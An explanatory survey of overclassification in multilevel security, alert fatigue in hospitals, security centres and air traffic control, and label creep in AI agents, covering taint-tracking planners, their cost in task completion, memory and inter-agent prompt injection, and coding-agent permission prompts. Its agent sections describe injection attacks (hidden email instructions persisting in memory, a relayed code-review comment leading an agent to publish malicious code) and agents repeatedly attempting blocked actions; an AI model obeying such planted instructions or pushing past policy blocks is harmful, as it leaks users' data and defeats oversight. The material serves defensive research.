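Most government systems now run at "system high", meaning every user is cleared for all the data on the machine, though not everyone needs to see all of it. The US government keeps Secret and Top Secret material on separate networks, and staff switch a keyboard and screen between computers. Smith notes that where people work at only a couple of levels, putting two computers on every desk costs less than a multilevel product.

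System-high operation avoids label creep by giving every file the highest label from the start. Nobody has to track what influenced a file on a Secret network, because the network treats every file as Secret until someone clears it for release. The restriction matters again when a file has to leave the network. *A New Strategy For Cots In Classified Systems* describes a study team that rejected system high because the team needed to connect high and low systems, and rejected multilevel operation because it needed mainstream commercial software.

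Between 1989 and 1999, the Royal Air Force spent £500 million on a system to manage stores at 80 bases. The system held Restricted data on items such as jet fuel and Secret data on items such as nuclear bombs. According to Anderson, it kept them separate by using two databases with a one-way connection. After classification rules eased at the end of the Cold War, almost all the remaining Secret data was static material such as operating manuals, which the RAF put on a CD and locked in a safe.

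### Bringing labels down by hand

Military work often requires information to move to a lower classification level. Analysts use Top Secret satellite images to choose targets, and the orders must then reach combat units whose radios can carry nothing above Secret. Smith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* calls this the exact opposite of the flow that the mechanism allows. Organisations therefore authorise certain people or programs to downgrade data, usually at a guard, a device that controls transfers between networks.

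Landwehr warned that if a system routinely overclassifies, people will routinely downgrade, and mistakes or deliberate leaks will be harder to notice among the legitimate requests. Smith reports a similar problem at guards with human reviewers. Military security officers tell of reviewers who come to approve everything without looking, partly to keep messages moving and partly out of boredom. This account is second-hand and gives no site or count of approvals, but the nature of the job makes it plausible. Even attentive reviewers could miss text that a word processor had kept after the author deleted it, or data that malicious software had hidden in an image.

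The Standard Mail Guard released an email only if an authorised author had reviewed it, marked it for release and signed it digitally. It also blocked messages that contained certain words. Other guards checked database records automatically, field by field, which is feasible when the format is rigid. Smith found no standard method for general use, and officials approved downgrading systems case by case.

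### Overclassification by people

Officials can also propagate labels themselves, by classifying a document more because of who worked on it than because of any secret in it. This happened with a study of computer security by a Defense Department task force under Willis Ware, which the RAND Corporation published in 1970. Schaefer quotes Ware as later explaining that the report was classified Confidential because government representatives had taken part, so its contents might appear to be official policy. As a result, Schaefer writes, findings that computer designers could have used did not circulate widely at the time.

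Officials also have an incentive to overclassify. An official who classifies a document too low may have to answer for a leak, while classifying it too high mostly harms people who never see it. JASON, a group of advisers to the US government, noted in a 2004 study that producers and users of secret information weigh risks and benefits very differently. Anderson, who summarises the study, adds that the grounds for classification have widened from possible military damage to economic harm and even political embarrassment.

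Organisations also overclassify because secrets are valuable to them. Senator Daniel Moynihan, in a critical study of government secrecy, wrote that "secrets become organizational assets", which agencies share only in exchange for other secrets. In his example, President Truman never learned that the American project Venona had decrypted Soviet messages, because the decrypts counted as Army property. More exact labelling would not cure this kind of overclassification, because it can happen even when it is clear what influenced a document.

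These cases show how overclassification happens but not how common it is. JASON's conclusion that the classification system was no longer fit for purpose is an expert judgement, not a measured error rate. Anderson gives one official count of a related kind of growth, in markings for information that was sensitive but not classified. US agencies used over 50 different markings of this kind before a reform that has taken more than a decade, and some agencies invented their own without coordination.

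Relaxing the rules was also risky. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government loosened many restrictions so that agencies could share intelligence, and access controls above Top Secret became largely discretionary. Anderson considers Edward Snowden's disclosures a consequence of that change.

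## False alarms and alert fatigue in monitoring

The reviewers at military guards who approved everything were reading messages that were nearly all safe to release. Intensive-care nurses, prescribing doctors, security analysts and air traffic controllers face a similar stream of warnings, most of which need no action. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention among people who receive many such warnings. The data on it is much better than the surviving anecdotes about label creep, though researchers disagree about when alert fatigue occurs and how to recognise it.

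### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers determine what share of alarms are true. The base rate b is the share of all events that are harmful. The detection rate d is the share of harmful events that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate f is the share of harmless events that do. By Bayes' theorem,

```
share of alarms that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)
```

Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful events and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million events, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, or 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are true.

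Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same figures for a medical test. When a 99% accurate test comes back positive, most people assume the patient is probably ill because they overlook how rare the disease is. Axelsson admitted being surprised by the answer too.

Better detection hardly changes the result. A detector that caught all 100 harmful events would still raise 9,999 false alarms. The false-positive rate matters far more:

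| False-positive rate | False alarms per million events | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

A conservative propagation rule keeps detection high but produces more false positives, so the person reading the alarms moves towards the top of this table.

Adding rules has the same effect, whether the monitor covers patients, network traffic or an AI agent's actions. Suppose a monitor applies ten independent rules to every event, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. A harmless event passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the monitor flags about 9.6% of harmless events. In the example above, that is about 95,600 false alarms. Even if the rules caught all 100 harmful events, only about 1 alarm in 960 would be true. Real rules tend to overlap,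 because an odd but harmless event may trip several at once, so their combined false-positive rate is lower, though it cannot fall below the 1% of a single rule.

Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which might log a million audit records a day. With two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate would be 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

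Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, and the prediction about the staff was a belief rather than a finding. But Axelsson also mentioned a piece of security lore that supports the prediction: the best time to get past a building's alarm system is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists have described several reactions to false alarms. In habituation, people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, even if they never decide to ignore it. In the cry-wolf effect, named after the fable and Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), people who have had false alarms lose trust and take the next alarm less seriously. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, David Getty and colleagues found that people reacted more slowly to warnings that were less likely to be true.

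James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton reported an experiment the same year in which people worked on a demanding task while alarms of known reliability went off. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true. Most of the others answered either every alarm or none.

Matching is a poor strategy unless something helps people choose which alarms to answer. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will catch only a quarter of the real events. If all the alarms look alike, it is better to answer every one or none, depending on the costs. Checking an alarm is worthwhile if

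```
probability that the alarm is true × cost of missing a real event > cost of checking
```

When 1 alarm in 100 is true, checking each alarm is worthwhile only if missing a real event would be more than 100 times as bad as making one check. A nurse who hears an alarm for cardiac arrest should therefore go and look, even if the alarm is usually wrong. But it may be sensible for a doctor to dismiss a notice about a cheaper equivalent drug.

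This kind of rational discount can look much like fatigue, since people ignore alarms in both cases. But a rational discount depends on how reliable and important each kind of alarm is, whereas fatigue also affects responses to alarms that deserve attention. An experiment with pilots, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), shows why the two can be hard to tell apart. When a system that warned of nearby aircraft produced more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less but did better at their other task. They may have stopped trusting the alerts, or sensibly moved their attention to where it was more useful.

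### Intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed count of hospital alarms. For 31 days in March 2013, the researchers stored every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

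Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of dangerous heart rhythms. They compared each alarm with all seven electrical traces of the heart and, where available, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Some had trivial causes, such as a patient brushing their teeth, which can set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Others occurred because the monitor undercounted heartbeats that showed up weakly in some traces, even when another trace showed them clearly.

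Many correct alarms were also of little use. The nurse scientists confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment.

The hospital had added to the noise by making several alarms audible that the manufacturer had set up as silent messages, including those for a slow heartbeat, a fast heartbeat and abnormal breathing. It also made a few others less insistent. Each added sound is easy to defend on its own, since nobody wants to miss a slow heartbeat, but the nurses heard all of them together.

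Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so their figures show conditions that could cause fatigue, not whether it occurred. They also cite one death that federal investigators linked to alarm fatigue. In 2010, a patient at a medical centre had a cardiac arrest after repeated alarms for a low heart rate, and no one working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

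Figures like San Francisco's are common. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false, and reports that nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off.

### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsafe doses and drugs that interact badly. It records whether the doctor changes the order or overrides the alert, so researchers have far more data on how doctors respond to these alerts than on responses to alarms in intensive care. In hospital records from 2001 to 2005, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 72% of interaction alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including this one, and found override rates from 46.2% to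 96.2%. The newest pooled estimate, from 44 studies, is that doctors override 79.8% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). It comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025).

A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are tired of alerts. The most common reason they give for overriding one is "will monitor", and a doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and then checks the patient's blood has taken the warning seriously. Some studies therefore had pharmacists or physicians judge whether each override was appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

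Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a way to tell fatigue from selective discounting. They examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which simply used the number of alerts as a proxy. They argue that fatigue would be a more likely explanation if doctors overrode every type of alert at similar rates. As a counterexample they point to a study of outpatient prescribing by Karen Nanji and colleagues, whose results Poly and colleagues tabulate:

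| Type of alert | Doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose too high for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |
| Different drug preferred by the insurer or hospital | 85.0% | 57% |

The doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss alerts about drug interactions and kidney function. Ray and colleagues suggest that doctors in this study may have underestimated how serious the interactions were, perhaps because of the way the software presented them. If so, emphasising the severity would help more than narrowing the alerts, which could create dangerous false negatives.

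Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure. Only 3 of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate, which means that in much of the literature on alert fatigue, readers cannot tell whether people overrode alerts because of fatigue or good judgement.

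The effect on patients is also uncertain. In the five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that examined harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events. But *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients and found little benefit from having interaction alerts. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). This could mean that most interaction alerts concern minor risks, in which case overriding them does little harm, or equally that the alerts fail because doctors override them.

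### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners who work in such centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised a great many false alarms, which they had to check by hand. But they attributed most of these to benign triggers, the paper's term for alarms where the tool correctly detects the behaviour its rule describes but the behaviour is legitimate, as when an administrator scans the company's own network.

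Benign triggers occur when a rule works as written but its result is useless to the person who receives it, as in the examples of the brief heart rhythms in San Francisco and the word count of a secret report. To avoid these alarms, the tool would need more information about the organisation, such as who its administrators are and when they run scans, because detecting the same behaviour more accurately would not remove them.

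These are practitioners' accounts, and the title's 99% is not a measured rate for the industry. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) ran a more direct test, asking 12 people working in security operations to judge real alarms. The participants classified 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% means little with so few participants, and accuracy is a misleading measure when true alarms are rare. If 99% of the alarms in a queue are false, an analyst who dismisses all of them is right 99% of the time and misses every attack. The weak justifications are more worrying, because they suggest that the participants often relied on impressions that an attacker might learn to exploit.

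### Little sign of crying wolf in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also get many needless alerts, but they seem to cope. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US facilities and counted 47% as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts showed no sign of the cry-wolf effect. They did not ignore more of the true alerts or react more slowly, and their facilities did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close.

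In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched recordings of controllers' radio calls with 607 conflict alerts. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres that handle cruising aircraft, or to 44% at facilities that handle traffic near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they had done so before the alert.

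Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning they were valid according to the algorithm but gave the controller no useful information. This is much higher than Wickens and colleagues' 47%, partly because nuisances include alerts about real conflicts that the controller has already dealt with.

The main difference from the other fields is probably that controllers do not depend on the alert to discover the problem. They watch the same aircraft on radar and plan the aircraft's paths minutes ahead, so the alert is a backup. A nurse with several patients often learns of a change only from the monitor, and a security analyst cannot read a million log entries a day. A controller can also check an alert quickly by looking at two aircraft on the screen, while an analyst may have to search several systems to explain one alarm.

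The share of true alerts matters too. Roughly half of the alerts in Wickens and colleagues' sample were true, compared with about 1 in 9 of the heart-rhythm alarms in San Francisco. Their finding may not hold at much higher false-alarm rates. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. It warns of a cry-wolf effect where frequent false alerts sound the same as other alarms. However, even these controllers received only about one conflict alert a day and had other tools for anticipating conflicts.

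Wickens and colleagues' comparison is also limited, because it covered only five facilities and would not reveal a loss of attention that affected all five equally. The Federal Aviation Administration had commissioned the 2007 study because controllers in several recent incidents seemed not to have responded properly to alerts.

Organisations can also give up on alerts that individual controllers still heed. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to deactivate their safety systems completely, but does not say how many. Once deactivated, those systems detected nothing, however attentive the controllers were.

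### What it costs to reduce alarms

Ranking alerts by importance is the most common remedy, and a hospital study from 2026 shows how strongly it affects the outcome. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on software that sorted alerts about questionable prescriptions into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
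|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |

The alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so rank alone does not explain the whole gap. Still, doctors went ahead with 51,629 prescriptions after a reminder. Downgrading an alert to a reminder had nearly the same effect as deleting it, except that the reminder still took up space on the screen. The study recommends using reminders only for low-risk problems, such as a drug prescribed for an unsuitable indication, but this is safe only if the hospital has judged the risk correctly.

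Hospitals can also remove alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that asked its physicians about 35 types of alert. Those they disliked most included a notice that the pharmacists' checking deadline had passed and one that the hospital would lose money on prescriptions for seven or more drugs. The hospital removed two types that it thought could be omitted with minimal risk. In the ten-rule example, dropping five of the rules would cut false positives from 9.6% to 4.9% of harmless events, but the system would miss any harmful event that only those five could catch.

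A high override rate is a poor guide to what would be lost by removing an alert. Poly and colleagues suggest revising drug-allergy alerts, since reviewers judge most overrides of them appropriate. On Nanji and colleagues' figures, doctors appropriately override about 712 of every 1,000 allergy alerts, inappropriately override about 62, and accept about 226. The 712 are pure nuisance, but removing allergy alerts altogether would also remove the 226 that doctors accept.

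If the software can identify the needless alerts within a type, it is better to remove only those. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records showing that a patient has tolerated the drug, which lowers the false-positive rate with little loss of detection, provided that the records are accurate. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a large US evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted drug alerts are associated with fewer medication errors and adverse drug events. This is more encouraging than Holbrook and colleagues' result for interaction alerts in general.

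Monitoring systems can also group related alarms into one. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors announce atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can persist for days, only when it starts and when it stops. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose a function like a snooze button that would let controllers suppress an alert, which would return automatically if the situation met further criteria. Both proposals keep the first warning, so they should cause few missed events, but neither study tested its proposal.

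Waiting for several signals before acting has greater drawbacks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) analyses such policies for suspected hackers, on the grounds that acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose a detector catches 70% of harmful events and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the base rate is again 1 in 10,000. If staff act on a single signal, 0.7% of their alarms are true. If they wait for two independent signals, the share rises to about 33%, but detection falls from 70% to 49% and intruders have more time before anyone responds. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the signals are rarely independent. For example, if an administrator's network scan sets off a false alarm on Monday, the same scan will probably set it off again on Tuesday.

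Some developers have begun using software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and suppresses them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that this method, like tiered alerts, has so far proved feasible only in single-site studies. But the software also learns from mistaken overrides. If it were trained on the overrides in Nanji and colleagues' study, it could hide the interaction and kidney warnings that those doctors wrongly dismissed.

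## Label creep in AI agents

An AI agent is like the analyst whose session label rose with each file they opened. But an agent may open many files for a single request, and their contents normally stay in its context until the task ends.

### One label for the whole context

An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A document opened at step 1 is therefore an input to every later step, even if only step 1 needed it.

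A language model runs the same calculation over all the text in its context, whatever the task, so nobody can tell which inputs shaped a particular reply. Searching the reply for copied words doesn't help. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, combine and rewrite their inputs, which can cause labels to be lost.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other organisations, describes label propagation through language models as an open problem. It says the cautious rule leads to "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label, defeating the purpose of tracking them.

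Designers can still label parts of the context separately, for instance by message or by source website. This records where each part came from, but the model's next reply still takes the join of all the labels, as if the whole context had a single label.

### The basic taint-tracking planner

Costa and colleagues describe a simple agent that follows this rule. They use it as a baseline for FIDES, their main system, which hides restricted data from the model. The part of an agent that decides what to do after each message is called the planner. Slightly simplified, theirs works as follows:

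```
1  when a message m with label ℓ arrives:
2      history := history followed by m
3      context label := context label ⊔ ℓ
4      if m is a user message or a tool result:
5          query the model with the history and its context label
6      if m is the model's request to call a tool:
7          request the call, with ℓ on the tool and every argument
8      if m is the model's final answer:
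9          finish, with ℓ on the answer
```

Label creep happens at line 3, where the join either leaves the context label unchanged or tightens it. No other line loosens the label.

At line 5, the model receives the whole history, and its reply gets the context label. If the reply requests a tool call, it arrives at line 6 with this label, and line 7 copies the label to the choice of tool and every argument. An email address that the user typed then has the same label as a paragraph from a secret report.

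A separate loop carries out the planner's tool calls and blocks any that violate a security policy. If a call passes, its result and anything the tool writes get the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. A result is therefore at least as restricted as the request that produced it. If an agent asks for the time after opening a secret file, the answer counts as secret.

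Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the tool call and its arguments are trusted. The other lets a tool send data only to people who have permission to read it.

### An office task in five steps

In one of the test tasks for office agents in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the agent to confirm that Alice Chen's employee record is on file, log a ticket saying so, and email a routine update to all staff. The user supplies the exact wording of the update, "The scheduled corporate update is complete."

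Suppose the company has 200 employees, five of whom work in human resources (HR). Only those five may read employee records or the HR section of the ticket system. The company enforces the second policy, so every recipient must be a permitted reader.

| Step | Event | Permitted readers of the context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request arrives | All 200 employees | Accepted |
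| 2 | The agent opens Alice Chen's record | Five HR staff | Allowed |
| 3 | The agent saves the ticket in the HR section | Five HR staff | Allowed, because only HR staff can read it |
| 4 | The ticket system replies "saved" | Five HR staff | The reply gets the HR label |
| 5 | The agent tries to email the update to all staff | Five HR staff | Blocked, because 195 recipients are not permitted readers |

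The user wrote the update before the agent opened the record, so the email contains nothing from the record. The system could check this by comparing the email with the user's wording. But agents usually compose their own messages, and comparing wording cannot show that the record didn't influence a newly written sentence.

The order of the steps matters, as it did for the analyst's memo about canteen hours. The system would have allowed the update if the agent had sent it before opening the record. Kolluri and colleagues note that planners in existing systems cause violations that better planning could avoid, because they have no information about the policies. Even a planner with this information can't always predict the label on a tool's result.

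Kolluri and colleagues use a looser policy for tools that send data out, allowing a call if either the decision to make it was trusted or every recipient may read the data. This policy would allow the update to go out, because no untrusted material has entered the context and the system can assume that the user intended the email. If the agent had also opened a message from an outside supplier, the email would fail both tests.

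### How far a label can tighten

Labels can't go on tightening forever. Kravchenko and colleagues prove a limit for labels made up of a set of permitted readers and a trust level. Let U be the set of all possible readers and T the set of trust levels, with |U| and |T| standing for their sizes. Give each label a score:

```
score = number of permitted readers + number of lower trust levels
```

The highest possible score is |U| + |T| − 1, for data that everyone may read and that has the highest trust level. Each time the label tightens, it loses at least one reader or drops at least one trust level, so the score falls by at least 1. The score can't fall below zero, so a label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times.

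For the company with 200 employees and two trust levels, the label can change at most 201 times. Reaching that limit would require a long series of documents that each excluded one more person. In the office task, a single document excluded 195 people, and one change was enough to block the email. The limit therefore does not guarantee that any useful permissions will remain.

Once the label has stopped tightening, the agent can keep working indefinitely, but the label never loosens. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that further reading can never clear a blocked message, because reading more can only shrink the set of permitted readers, not add a missing recipient. Agents often keep trying anyway. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most of their failed runs, the agent repeatedly attempted actions that the policy did not allow.

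### What plain label tracking costs

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, which cover four simulated settings. They ran the basic planner with the model GPT-4o, first without policy checks and then with them, and averaged the results over five runs. There were no attacks in these runs, so every task that the checks prevented was a loss to the user:

| Setting | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
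|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The simple average of the four settings fell from about 84% to 42%. In separate runs with attacks, the checks reduced successful prompt injections from 152 to zero.

The policy did not block travel tasks because many of them use tools that it allows in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, and none of these tasks leaked any. How much the same propagation rule interferes with an agent's work therefore depends heavily on what the agent has to do after reading untrusted material.

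Label creep also depends on the initial labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted everywhere if any attack in AgentDojo used it. For example, if one attack hid instructions in the body of an email, the body of every email counted as untrusted, including emails from coworkers. More precise initial labels might have let the agent complete some more tasks.

Some of the blocked tasks were inherently dangerous. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. An attacker who could edit the file could redirect the money, and the labels would be the same whether or not anyone had edited it. These blocks count as false positives only because the files in this test were harmless.

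Mistakes by the model can tighten labels too. In one Slack task that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES, the user had named the channel, but GPT-4o fetched the list of channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so fetching it restricted everything the agent did afterwards.

In three of the four settings, the plain tracker's loss was considerably greater than the loss of up to 30% that Kolluri and colleagues report for defences of this general kind. They dispute the comparison behind such figures because it allows defended agents no human approvals but allows undefended agents, in effect, an unlimited number.

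AgentDojo may also understate how much label creep affects longer tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues chose not to use it, partly because its tasks are short and typically end once the agent has read something and acted on it. In tasks this short, a label that has become too restrictive has few later actions to block.

### Labels in memory

Starting a new conversation clears an agent's context, much as logging out reset the analyst's session. But many assistants now have a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next, and that information can include an attacker's instructions. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant that read a malicious email and stored its hidden instructions. With the model Gemini 3.1 Pro and a memory that searches past conversations, the attack still worked 85% of the time after 100 harmless sessions.

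One tested defence is a simple propagation rule that marks as tainted anything from the inbox and any memory the assistant writes after reading the inbox. If a later session retrieves a tainted memory, that session also becomes tainted, and the system blocks every tool that sends email. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a similar approach, which attaches the label to the memory entry itself so that it persists across sessions.

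The rule stopped all the attacks but made the assistant much worse at ordinary work. Das and colleagues measured its success on seven kinds of harmless task. With the same model and memory, the rule lowered the average success rate from 99% to 71%. The harmonic mean, which drops to zero if any one kind of task always fails, fell from 99% to zero. The assistant could no longer read an email and then send a reply, a large part of what people want from an email assistant. With the three other memory designs they tested, the average fell by 23 to 29 percentage points.

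Taint spreads at a rate that depends on how the system retrieves memories. The design in this example takes the eight stored passages that best match the user's latest message and adds them to the context automatically. If 10% of the stored passages are tainted, and the search is as likely to pick a tainted passage as any other, the chance that at least one of the eight is tainted is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A session that retrieves a tainted passage will write more tainted memories, which makes the next session more likely to retrieve one. Another design adds the whole list of memories to every conversation, so one tainted entry would block outgoing email in every later session.

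Deleting the original email does not solve the problem if the assistant has already written summaries based on it. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, current defences typically check memory entries when the system writes them but not afterwards. No method yet guarantees that deleting an entry also removes its influence.

### Labels in messages between agents

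Agents that work together also pass labels to one another. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a team of agents that reviews and publishes software. The attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed change. The reviewing agent includes it in a summary, which the system stores in memory, and a second agent later relies on that summary and publishes malicious code. If the summary had kept the comment's untrusted label, the system could have stopped the second agent. But a rule that preserves the label would also restrict that agent when an outsider's comment is harmless.

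*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of how the arrangement of agents affects this spread. Each simulated task was a random network of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulation divided the calls among the agents and used two labels, low and high. Certain calls introduced the high label. An agent that received high-labelled information became high itself, even if it only passed the information on, and nothing could lower its label afterwards.

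They compared ten layouts:

| Layout | Connections |
|---|---|
| Mesh | Every agent connects to every other agent |
| Star | All agents connect through a central orchestrator |
| Ring | Each agent connects to two neighbours |
| Hierarchy | Agents connect through two managers and a supervisor |
| Random (five versions) | Each pair connects with a set probability, from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Ideal | Agents connect only where the task requires it |

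Labels spread further when messages pass through intermediate agents. In a star, a confidential result that an HR agent sends to a payroll agent has to go through the orchestrator. The orchestrator becomes high and passes this label on with any information it relays later, even to agents that have nothing to do with HR. In a mesh, the HR agent can send the result directly, so only the payroll agent becomes high.

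Gregory and colleagues measured the loss as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it:

```
loss = high-labelled tool calls / all tool calls
excess loss = loss − loss in the ideal layout
```

The first experiment used five agents and tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, with one sensitive call in each task. The excess loss grew with task length in layouts that lacked some of the direct connections the task needed. The mesh has all of them, so it matched the ideal layout.

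The other experiments used tasks of 20 calls. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. Across the nine fixed layouts, denser networks, those with a larger share of the possible connections, almost always had lower losses (Spearman rank correlation −0.96). The loss also tended to rise with the average number of steps between agents (correlation 0.87 when tasks had ten sensitive calls).

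Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 reduced the loss, because each agent has its own context and therefore its own label. But every connection between agents is another channel to monitor. A full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 connections, so the same increase raises that number from 10 to 190.

Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the loss in every layout. But the excess loss rose, because the loss fell most in the ideal layout.

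Gregory and colleagues suggest that sparser random networks could perform nearly as well as a mesh with far less monitoring. A connection probability of 0.3 gives 70% fewer connections than a mesh on average, but the five-agent network they generated with that probability happened to have a density of 0.7, or only 30% fewer. Its good result is therefore weak evidence for sparse networks. The correlation of −0.96 is also based on only nine layouts, and the star and hierarchy, unlike the others, have extra agents that only relay information.

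The simulation did not run a language model, and the loss is a proxy for harm to users. It counts high-labelled calls, which a policy might block, but in practice policies would allow many of them, such as saving the ticket in the HR section. The loss also includes the sensitive calls themselves, so a task with 10 sensitive calls out of 20 has a loss of at least 50% in any layout. The simulation is more useful for comparing layouts than for predicting how many tasks real agents would fail to finish.

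Even the ideal layout had losses, because some tool calls need the results of sensitive ones. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better system design can slow label creep but cannot prevent it, and that agents will also need a safe way to lower labels.

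## Permission prompts in coding agents and their replacements

A coding agent writes and tests software by running commands on a developer's computer, where one bad command can delete a week's work or send a password to a stranger. The simplest safeguard asks the user to approve every action of a risky type. It needs no labels because it treats all such actions as suspect.

### Why almost every command needs approval

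Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command (a line of text that starts one or more programs) or used the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls these defaults "purposefully conservative". According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent may now run a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking.

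The rule is broad because the text of a command often does not determine what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and recompile a program. The Makefile, a file of instructions in the project folder, determines what the command removes. In one of the paper's two example projects, the command deletes only the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. A rule based only on the command's text has to stop the command in both projects or in neither.

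The user who answers the prompt has the same problem, since the prompt shows the command but not its effects. Approval also doesn't limit the command, which can write to any file the user's account can change.

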